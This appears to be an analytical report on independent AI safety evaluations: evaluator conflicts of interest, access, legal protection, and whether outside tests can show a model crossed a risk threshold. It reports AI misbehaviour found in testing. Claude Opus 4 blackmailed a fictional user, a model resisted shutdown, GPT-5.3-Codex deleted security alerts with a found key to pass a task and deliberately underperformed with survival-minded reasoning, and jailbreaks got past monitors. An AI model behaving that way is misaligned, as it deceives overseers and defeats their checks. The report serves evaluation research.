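| Security firms | Apparently the firms | xAI for Grok; nobody for R1's weights | The firms | The firms | The firms, if a model does badly |
| CAISI | US government | Nobody, for published weights | CAISI, sometimes with universities and other agencies | Commerce Department | American developers, if Chinese models do badly |
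| UK AISI | UK government | Developers of closed models; nobody for published weights | UK AISI | UK government, and perhaps developers of closed models | No obvious commercial winner |
| METR | Not AI companies, it says | Developers of closed models; nobody for published weights | METR | METR, and developers where it has signed an agreement | METR, if a result attracts attention |
| Fangcun AI | Not DeepSeek, it says | DeepSeek, through its public interface | Fangcun | Fangcun | Fangcun, if demand for AI safety products grows |
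| Rival laboratories | Their own company | xAI for Grok; nobody for R1's weights | Their own staff | Their own company | Their own company, if a competitor looks careless |
| xAI's unnamed tester | Undisclosed | Presumably xAI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | xAI, which cited the result |

### Companies with something to sell

Cisco, SplxAI and the other security firms sell protection against the failures they reported. SplxAI's report on Grok 4 was partly a product demonstration, since the best scores came from a prompt written by its own tool. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators should not sell advice or repairs to the companies they assess, a rule they borrow from American law on financial auditors. The rule wouldn't strictly apply to the security firms, because their likely customers were businesses building on Grok or R1, not xAI or DeepSeek, but frightening results still help them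 sell their products. In SplxAI's favour, it also reported that a short, ordinary system prompt fixed most of the problem.

Rival laboratories also gain when a competitor looks reckless. A reciprocal arrangement can reduce the temptation to exaggerate. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models, each knowing that the other was about to publish too. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that they relaxed some of the outer safeguards so that these wouldn't interfere with the tests. Anthropic reported "concerning behavior" in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI found that Claude models did less well against some jailbreaks. Barak, Marks and Amodei had no such arrangement with xAI or DeepSeek.

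### Government institutes

NIST says President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China, so the choice to evaluate DeepSeek was not entirely CAISI's own. Its other tasks include assessing international competition and "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' AI. CAISI is also the American industry's main government contact for testing, so it works with the companies whose models it compares with Chinese ones.

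Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the September 2025 report as proof that "American AI dominates". He added that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". He meant the danger of depending on a weaker and less secure product, whereas capability thresholds are meant to identify models powerful enough to help someone cause serious harm. If DeepSeek's models trailed far behind, they would be less useful to someone planning an attack.

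A political interest like this is more likely to affect which models CAISI tests, what it compares them with and what it puts in its headlines than to produce false scores. The 2025 headline about DeepSeek's costs fits this pattern, though CAISI's later cost comparison mostly favoured DeepSeek V4. Political control can also delay unfavourable findings about a Chinese model, as may have happened with CAISI's R1 results.

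UK AISI has less of an obvious reason to want Chinese models to do badly. But it tests closed models only with their developers' consent, and Brundage and colleagues count this reliance on goodwill as a possible conflict of interest. A developer that disliked a report could refuse early access to its next model, whereas DeepSeek can't take back weights that the institute has already downloaded. UK AISI therefore has more reason to be tactful about closed models than about open ones, though nothing in its published results on GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro shows that it acted on this incentive.

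### METR and Fangcun

METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. But critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Kalkar and colleagues describe a wider problem, in which many evaluators share professional and social circles with laboratory employees and think about AI risk in similar ways, so they may all overlook the same things.

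Such ties could push METR's measurement of Grok 4 up or down, because a long time horizon helps xAI advertise the model but also worries people who fear loss of control.

Fangcun says it received no funding, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times. It calls itself independent, and its core members come from Tsinghua University. But it is a company that sees AI safety as a product direction, and its chief executive told Global Times that a faster-growing industry needs more third-party organisations, a category that would include Fangcun.

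Critics have also accused safety researchers in general of designing tests to grab headlines. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes how Anthropic's researchers got Claude Opus 4 to blackmail a fictional user by closing off its other options one by one. UK AISI reported in July 2025 that many tests for scheming relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. The researchers reply that extreme examples show what a model might do, even if they don't show that it will. The criticism applies less to Fangcun's shutdown test, because the group reported both the alarming figure and how much it fell when the instructions changed.

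### xAI's "third-party testing"

The Grok 4 card's claim about whole cyberattacks relies on a tester that xAI did not name. Brundage and colleagues found that other developers also sometimes leave their evaluators unnamed, which makes it hard to follow up. The card mentions UK AISI only as the maker of the free software that xAI used for its own hacking test. Anyone can use that software, so the mention is not evidence that the institute tested Grok 4.

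To trust the claim, readers would need the tester's name and the tester's confirmation that xAI had described the result correctly. If they knew the name, they could ask who paid for the test, whether xAI had approved the wording, and whether the tester did other business with the company. They would also need to know which version of Grok 4 the tester used, whether its refusals were turned off, what tools it had, which tasks it attempted, and how many times it tried each one.

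"Below the level of a human professional" is also unclear unless the reader knows who the professionals were and how much time they had for the task. A model could fall well short of an expert with ten years of experience and still outperform someone in their first security job.

These requests are not unusual. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to explain what a test covers, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. Canadian government guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, says disclosure should let readers judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, let other evaluators repeat it. xAI could have followed most of this guidance while withholding details that would help an attacker, as UK AISI and CAISI did when they published their ten attempts with Kimi K3. As it stands, the label "third-party" gives readers little assurance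 beyond xAI's own word.

Even the outside tests named in the card have a tie to xAI. The card's reference list credits Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, as a co-author of the virology test, MASK and AgentHarm. There is no sign that this raised Grok 4's scores, which were worrying on both the virology test and MASK.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI and five other companies signed a White House document in September 2026 that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The pledge is voluntary, and evaluators still have no uniform rules. SpaceXAI could keep the pledge and again leave the tester unnamed in a future Grok card.

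### The price of seeing more

An evaluator with no tie to the developer is freer to publish but usually sees less. By contrast, METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to tell anyone outside the laboratories what it found. It explained this in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* and asked people not to describe the work as an audit.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let "embedded" evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay directly. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter that week asking that such evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the laboratories. Accenture appears not to meet this condition, because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, according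 to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic says that in the long run, funding for the evaluators should come from pooled or government sources.

Control over publication has been harder to settle. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' reports on 5 October. Anthropic said this was not true of all its talks. It said evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information. That could still remove important evidence, because the details a company considers most secret are sometimes the ones that show how risky a model is.

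Apollo Research's November agreement with OpenAI is a compromise. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, an issue of Zvi's newsletter, six Apollo staff will spend four months inside the company with access to training data, unreleased models and researchers. OpenAI may ask them to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

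Fangcun did not need permission to publish, but it saw only the responses from DeepSeek's public interface. Apollo will be able to investigate why a model behaves as it does, but readers will have to accept some gaps in the evidence. Apollo's position is probably better for a threshold finding, provided it reports those gaps.

Open weights ease the trade-off between access and independence, since UK AISI can study DeepSeek V4 Pro thoroughly without depending on DeepSeek for access. For closed models, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) suggests that more data or computing power may make some important audits possible even when a company resists giving deeper access. Laws could also help. Kalkar and colleagues report that, from 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have yearly independent audits of their catastrophic-risk assessments.

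### Terms of service and legal protection

An outsider who tests a closed model may be breaking the developer's rules. In March 2024, researchers published an open letter warning that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often prohibited research into their models' weaknesses. 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell’AI* explains that companies could suspend researchers' accounts or sue them, and that researchers had no formal way to appeal a suspension. More than 200 people signed, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*, and they asked for a "safe harbor" for responsible testing. 01net does not list xAI or DeepSeek among the companies, and terms may have changed since, so we can't tell from the letter whether xAI allows researchers to jailbreak Grok today.

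A competitor can also lose the access it needs for safety tests because of an unrelated dispute. In August 2025, the month the two companies published their tests of each other, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of Anthropic's terms connected with training GPT models, according to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*.

People who look for flaws in ordinary software have legal protections and established ways to report what they find. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) pointed out that AI testers did not yet have the same. Two years later, Adan and colleagues still listed lost access and legal threats among the risks to researchers. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state officially recognise qualified AI evaluators, but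 it doesn't require developers to use them. Recognition also does little to help a student who finds a flaw in Grok without being invited to test it.

R1's weights offer a tester more practical protection than any of this, since there is no account to suspend.

### Results that others have repeated

An evaluator's stake in the result is a reason to look for mistakes in its work, but it doesn't prove there are any. The best check is for someone with a different stake to run a similar test.

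Security firms, CAISI and DeepSeek itself all found that R1's safeguards are weak, so the finding does not depend on any one evaluator's independence. DeepSeek's agreement is the strongest evidence, because the company had every reason to want a better result.

The claims about Grok 4 have narrower support. Three security firms found the model easy to jailbreak, but they share a commercial interest, so a test by a fourth firm would add less than a government test would. An anonymous tester and a researcher at OpenAI made similar complaints. xAI supported part of the finding by reporting how much Grok 4's refusals depended on the system prompt.

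CAISI, UK AISI and the research group Epoch AI all found that Chinese or open-weight models trail the best American ones. They disagree about by how much, and nobody outside CAISI can repeat its exact calculation for DeepSeek V4. Two governments produced the Kimi K3 result together, so it counts as a single assessment.

Several other results depend on a single source. Only Anthropic has the questions behind Amodei's statement about DeepSeek and biological weapons. Fangcun's shutdown figure is only a few weeks old, and CAISI's work on DeepSeek can't be used to check that figure because it covered different models and behaviour. Another group could repeat Fangcun's test through the same public interface if it had the scenarios. To repeat the test that xAI cited for Grok 4, a group would first need to know what the test was.

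Evaluators with opposing interests can make the same mistake if they use the same methods. Cisco and DeepSeek both drew on HarmBench, and neither checked whether R1's harmful answers would have worked.

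## Whether outside evidence can support a threshold claim

Even an outside evaluator with good access and no stake in the result will find it much easier to show that a model is above a capability threshold than below it. One well-documented success can show that a model is above the threshold, if the threshold describes what the model did. A failure is weaker evidence that the model is below it, because the evaluator may have used poor tools or tested the wrong skill.

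### What successes and failures prove

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a misleading test result. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on 5% of the flaws in a test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Another team then gave the same model better supporting software, and it succeeded on 71% with one attempt and 100% with several. If the threshold had been 50%, the same model would have been far below it in the first test and far above it in the second. *Frontier Lag* (2026) calls a claim about ability that leaves out the elicitation method "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

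Bayes' rule shows how uneven the two kinds of evidence are. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking that a model is equally likely to be above or below a threshold. A model above it passes the test with probability *d*, and a model below it passes anyway with probability *f*. Then

P(above, given a pass) = *d* / (*d* + *f*)

P(above, given a failure) = (1 − *d*) / [(1 − *d*) + (1 − *f*)].

If passing the test requires the dangerous ability itself, no model below the threshold can pass (*f* = 0). A pass then shows that the model is above the threshold, even if *d*, the chance that such a model passes, is small. How much a failure shows depends heavily on *d*. A failure lowers the probability that the model is above the threshold from 50% to 9% if *d* is 0.9, but only to 47% if *d* is 0.1. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models a case like the second, in which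 the detection rate drops to 0.1 beyond a certain level of danger, perhaps because evaluators can't afford to design new tests.

In practice *f* is rarely zero, because most tests use easier or safer tasks in place of the real ones. With *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3, a pass raises the probability only to 75%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that excelling on all three of its hacking tests is "necessary but not sufficient" for the company's High level in cybersecurity.

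Kimi K3 completed one attack on The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, which shows that it can attack a small, poorly protected network. But a model reaches the High threshold by removing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". K3's result doesn't meet that description because nobody was defending the simulated network. It would have been enough for a threshold defined as completing an attack on an undefended network of that size.

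A success also needs good records, because a pass mark alone doesn't show whether the model could have passed without a shortcut. In one of OpenAI's own simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex was supposed to avoid setting off alarms. It set them off, then found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts and reached the goal. After OpenAI closed this loophole, the model failed the task. It took a similar shortcut in another task, but after OpenAI removed that one, it solved the problem as intended.

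An evaluator must do far more to show that a model is below a threshold. Like OpenAI's framework, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for tests in which the model doesn't refuse and for further training of open-weight models. It also calls for enough scenarios to cover the main threats and checks for deliberate underperformance. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), an outline for arguing that a model can't do dangerous hacking, adds an independent review of how the testers drew out the model's ability, including transcripts of individual runs.

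The evaluator also needs a margin for whatever the tests missed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes choosing a test result that indicates a model is still some distance from the threshold, measured in months or computing power. An outsider could also set such a margin, but would have to guess how quickly the developer's next model or better tools might use it up.

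All this work still assumes that the model performs as well as it can. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that a model with an ability can behave exactly like one without it, so testers can't establish from behaviour alone that the ability is missing unless they assume that the model cooperates. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions in subjects like biology and chemistry, and in some cases its reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival". Further training can counter this, but Barnett and Thiergart note that it works only for abilities that people know how to demonstrate to the model.

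For misuse, at least, evaluators only need to draw out more of what a model can do than an attacker could, not everything it could ever do. An evaluator might therefore reasonably conclude that a model wouldn't help amateurs past a certain point, while admitting that a government with specialists might get more from it.

### From GPT-5.3-Codex to GLM-5.2

Comparison with another model looks like a way around much of this work. An outsider can find a model whose developer has published a determination, then show that the undocumented model is equally capable. OpenAI reasoned in a similar way about gpt-oss, whose worst-case version was weaker than o3 on most tests, when o3 was itself below High. For GLM-5.2, the argument runs:

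1. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity.
2. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on short hacking tasks.
3. Models that perform equally well on such tasks are on the same side of the High threshold.
4. GLM-5.2 therefore reaches High.

The first step is true but weaker than it sounds. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex reached High, and was taking a precaution because it couldn't rule the level out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a stronger claim, calling it "our first model that hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026). The system card is the better guide because it gives the reasoning. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the warning scores OpenAI had set on all three of its hacking tests.

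The comparison could show at most that nobody can rule out High for GLM-5.2. Even this doesn't follow automatically, because what an evaluator can rule out depends on which tests it has run. Outsiders could try to run two of OpenAI's three tests on GLM-5.2, since OpenAI took their challenges from public sources. OpenAI developed the third, a set of simulated networks, for its own use, and the card doesn't give the warning scores for any of the three tests.

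The third step is the weakest. OpenAI's previous coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on short tasks, yet OpenAI placed the two on opposite sides of the risk threshold. The table includes results from Irregular, a security company that tested both models.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking challenges (OpenAI) | About the same | About the same |
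| CVE-Bench, known flaws in web applications (OpenAI) | 87% | 90% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws (Irregular) | 75% | 72% |
| Avoiding detection (Irregular) | 52% | 53% |
| Simulated network attacks (Irregular) | 68% | 86% |
| Simulated networks, share of 15 scenarios passed (OpenAI) | 53% | 80% |
| OpenAI's conclusion | Not High | Treated as High |

The clear differences are in the attacks on simulated networks, where a model has to link many steps together. GLM-5.2 is weaker on these attacks. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. Equal performance on short tasks therefore can't show that GLM-5.2 belongs in the High category, and its results on longer tasks suggest that it may belong with GPT-5.2-Codex.

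OpenAI's judgement may also have depended on a very small difference. The company wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the consistency that High requires, and it uses CVE-Bench to measure consistency. If the CVE-Bench result was decisive, the warning score lay between 87% and 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three runs out of 102, which could easily come from chance. Even with the same test, an outsider would have trouble telling whether another model was above or below that score.

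A different comparison suggests the opposite, that GLM-5.2 is below OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, and OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex "does not reach High capability on cybersecurity". This is weak evidence, because overall scores are a poor guide to hacking ability, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on which comparison the outsider chooses. Both government institutes also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, but that comparison can't support a threshold claim because Anthropic's policy had no cybersecurity threshold.

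GLM-5.2's failures on long attacks don't all count against a High label. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High even though it solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of planning and carrying out attacks in several stages. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 also solved nothing, though it often got through the early stages. GLM-5.2's failure on this test is therefore no reason to rule out High, but the two zero scores can't show which model is better.

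The case for the precautionary label is stronger for Kimi K3 than for GLM-5.2. Irregular ran its own copy of K3 and confirmed that it had solved a CyScenarioBench challenge, the first time an open-weight model had done so in the firm's tests. GPT-5.3-Codex had not done this, though Irregular might have got better results from it with later methods. But K3 solved nothing in the firm's hardest test, which involves finding flaws in real software.

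High is a level of ability, so safeguards don't affect whether GLM-5.2 reaches it, but they do affect what should follow if it does. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with automated monitoring, penalties for suspicious accounts and identity checks for people who often use its more dangerous features. Testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the monitor and found six jailbreaks that worked on every request in a small set, and UK AISI developed a general jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI still judged the remaining risk low enough, partly because it could detect and ban people who got through. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, can't ban someone who runs a private copy, so the same level of ability would leave more risk.

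Published tests neither show that GLM-5.2 reaches OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity nor rule it out, though its results on long attacks make it less likely to reach that level than GPT-5.3-Codex. A careful developer with a model this close to the threshold would have tested it with its refusals removed before publishing the weights. CAISI noted that Z.ai had reported no results of its own on hacking ability or safeguards.

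### Whose threshold applies?

The argument about GLM-5.2 uses OpenAI's threshold, which Z.ai never agreed to. When a developer has published no threshold, an outsider can use one from another developer or a government, or set its own.

Another developer's threshold is useful because it already exists, usually with published results for models that the developer has judged against it. But thresholds differ between developers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the cybersecurity thresholds of three companies. OpenAI's High level depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model's help with attacks adds expected harm "at severe scale". The same ability can therefore meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's, so an outsider who wants a particular result can choose the threshold that produces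 it.

Developers' policies are also too loose to supply everything a borrowed threshold needs. Stelling and colleagues found that a company combining the best practices of all twelve developers they studied would score only 51% overall, and just 28% on analysing and evaluating risk, which includes saying how much risk is tolerable. Many companies also use noncommittal phrases such as "may consider", even for a step as serious as pausing development. An outsider can borrow the description of a dangerous ability from these documents, but often can't find a clear statement of what should happen next.

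Borrowed standards can also become looser over time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that developers often judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, and that they choose different baselines. If the baseline rises with each release, total risk can grow unnoticed, as could have happened when xAI compared Grok 4.20 with earlier models. A threshold tied to a fixed ability is safer to borrow than one tied to what other models can already do.

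A government's threshold would be the best choice in principle, because it would apply to every company and could carry legal consequences, but there isn't one to use. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that nobody has published a single, generally accepted set of thresholds. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophe by the deaths or damage it causes, so a tester would still have to work out which abilities could cause one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that companies' own policies could lead to agreement on which risks to track and how to measure them, ideally with outside auditors holding everyone to the same standard.

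Evaluators can define their own thresholds in terms of behavior their tests can observe. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives the example of a model that starts inside a network, writes malicious code and moves between machines with a high probability of escaping standard security software. A tester can check this directly, but a threshold that relies on a word like "severe" is hard to check. An evaluator who chooses both the threshold and the test can influence the result. Publishing the threshold before testing would address that problem, but other experts may still reject the threshold, as they may with Shanghai AI Laboratory's. The developer also has no obligation to act on the result.

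Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum instead. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year (*N*) by the chance of success (*P*) and the harm from each success (*h*). The harm a model adds is the difference between this figure with and without AI, summed over all kinds of attack. They then multiply this total by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a public API, below 1 for restricted access and possibly above 1 for open weights.

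Suppose criminals make 100,000 attempts of one kind each year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The yearly harm is $200 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 120,000 and the success rate to 1.5%, the harm rises to $360 million, so the model adds $160 million. If open weights doubled the exposure, the same ability would add $320 million. (These numbers are invented, but they show how a model could stay below a harm threshold on its developer's servers and exceed it as a free download.)

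The real inputs are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for worldwide harm from cybercrime, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The $1 billion figure in the two state laws is 0.2% of the central estimate, a change too small to detect in a total known so roughly. They acknowledge that the comparison is also loose, because California's law concerns damage from a single incident, not a yearly total. They call their other values illustrative, and their evidence is weakest on how release conditions affect harm, the most important input for open-weight models. In biology, they found too little evidence to propose any number.

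For hacking, OpenAI's High level is probably the most useful threshold for outsiders currently, because it describes an ability that testers can assess without first estimating worldwide losses. Some of its terms, such as "reasonably hardened", are vague, so an evaluator should write down how it interprets them before running any tests, and say whether Google's wording would lead to a different answer. Any verdict would depend on the wording and interpretation chosen, and it wouldn't show that the developer had broken a promise.

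### Which parts outsiders can supply

The next table compares each kind of outside evidence with the four parts of a threshold determination. The last row lists what only the developer can supply.

| Evidence | Threshold | Measurement of ability | Rule for a verdict | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism from rival researchers | None | None that others can check | None | Points out missing documents and weak refusals |
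| Jailbreak tests | None | None; they measure willingness to answer | None | How easily refusals and filters fail |
| Hazardous-knowledge benchmarks | None | Knowledge, as a lower bound | No agreed cut-off | None |
| US government benchmark comparisons | None | Ability relative to other models | None; a gap in months | Some tests of refusals and hijacking |
| Cyber ranges | A described ability, not an official threshold | Whole attacks, without defenders | Completing the range shows the ability | Whether safeguards stop the attack |
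| Time horizons | None | Length of tasks a model can do alone | None | None |
| Shutdown tests | None | None; they measure behaviour | None | How often the model resists in a test |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's assessments | Yellow and red lines | Tests in seven areas | Sorts risks into zones | Considers how people use the model |
| Further training of open weights | Borrowed | Closest estimate of the worst case | Borrowed | Most of it, since refusals offer little protection |
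| **Only the developer can supply** | The threshold it will act on | Its private results, and access to a closed model without safeguards | The reasons for its own decision | How well its private monitoring and account checks work |

Outsiders have produced many measurements but very few rules for judging whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. More benchmarks would not fix this, because even a large number of scores can't settle the question without a cut-off. An institute could do more by publishing in advance the result that would lead it to say a model had crossed a named threshold.

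When deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI counts a refusal as a successful answer, so that refusals can't make the model look less capable than it is. This may overstate what the model knows, but it is a sensible way to err when the aim is to rule out danger. Outside testers can apply the same rule even with only public access, if they can tell a refusal from a wrong answer.

### Open-weight models and the developer's duty

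Outside tests may well be adequate for open-weight models. UK AISI points out that once the weights are public, developers can no longer rely on monitoring, filters or bans. Their private knowledge of these safeguards therefore matters much less. Outsiders can study the model's abilities as thoroughly as the developer can, and a government institute may have more relevant expertise and less reason to present the model favourably. For example, METR's report on R1 is a much better guide to what that model could do on its own than anything DeepSeek published at launch.

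But open weights also help attackers. According to Barnett and Thiergart, evaluators can rule out misuse only if they are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Evaluators of a closed model may have an advantage, such as a version without refusals that nobody else can use, but they have little advantage when the weights are public. Open weights therefore let outsiders measure a model well but make it harder for them to show that it is below a threshold.

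Any such finding can also go out of date, because someone may later build better software for the model, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies if this happens, so a claim that the model is below a threshold needs a larger margin than the same claim about a closed one.

The opposing view is that accepting outside tests relieves developers of their own duty. The best reason for this view is that only the developer is sure to have full access before release, and the assessment has to happen then because, as Zhang stresses, releasing weights is irreversible. The institutes that assessed Kimi K3 before its weights were public, for instance, could run only some of their hacking tests.

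Developers also have an incentive not to publish their findings. OpenAI disclosed that testers had found jailbreaks that got past GPT-5.3-Codex's monitor, and critics can use that admission against it. A developer that publishes nothing avoids the embarrassment and leaves taxpayers or charities to pay for the tests. Z.ai compared its model with others when the comparison helped sales. It described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, although CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test. If Z.ai believed its own comparison, it had even more reason to check how much the model could help a hacker.

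The duty would be less convincing if it required every small developer to repeat OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, which assumed a well-funded attacker. A small company with a weak model could reasonably rely on cheap tests that the model clearly fails. Neither condition applies to Z.ai, whose market value was about $65 billion in July 2026 and whose model was probably the most capable open-weight model at release.

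Regulators could use outside tests and still require developers to assess their own models. If an institute can't rule out that a model has crossed a named threshold, a law could require the developer to publish its own determination and the reasons for it. For an open-weight model, the developer would have to publish before releasing the weights, so the institute would need early access. Barnett and Thiergart likewise think tests can mark the latest point at which somebody must act, but shouldn't be treated as a guarantee of safety. GLM-5.2's results aren't a threshold determination, but they would justify asking Z.ai for one.
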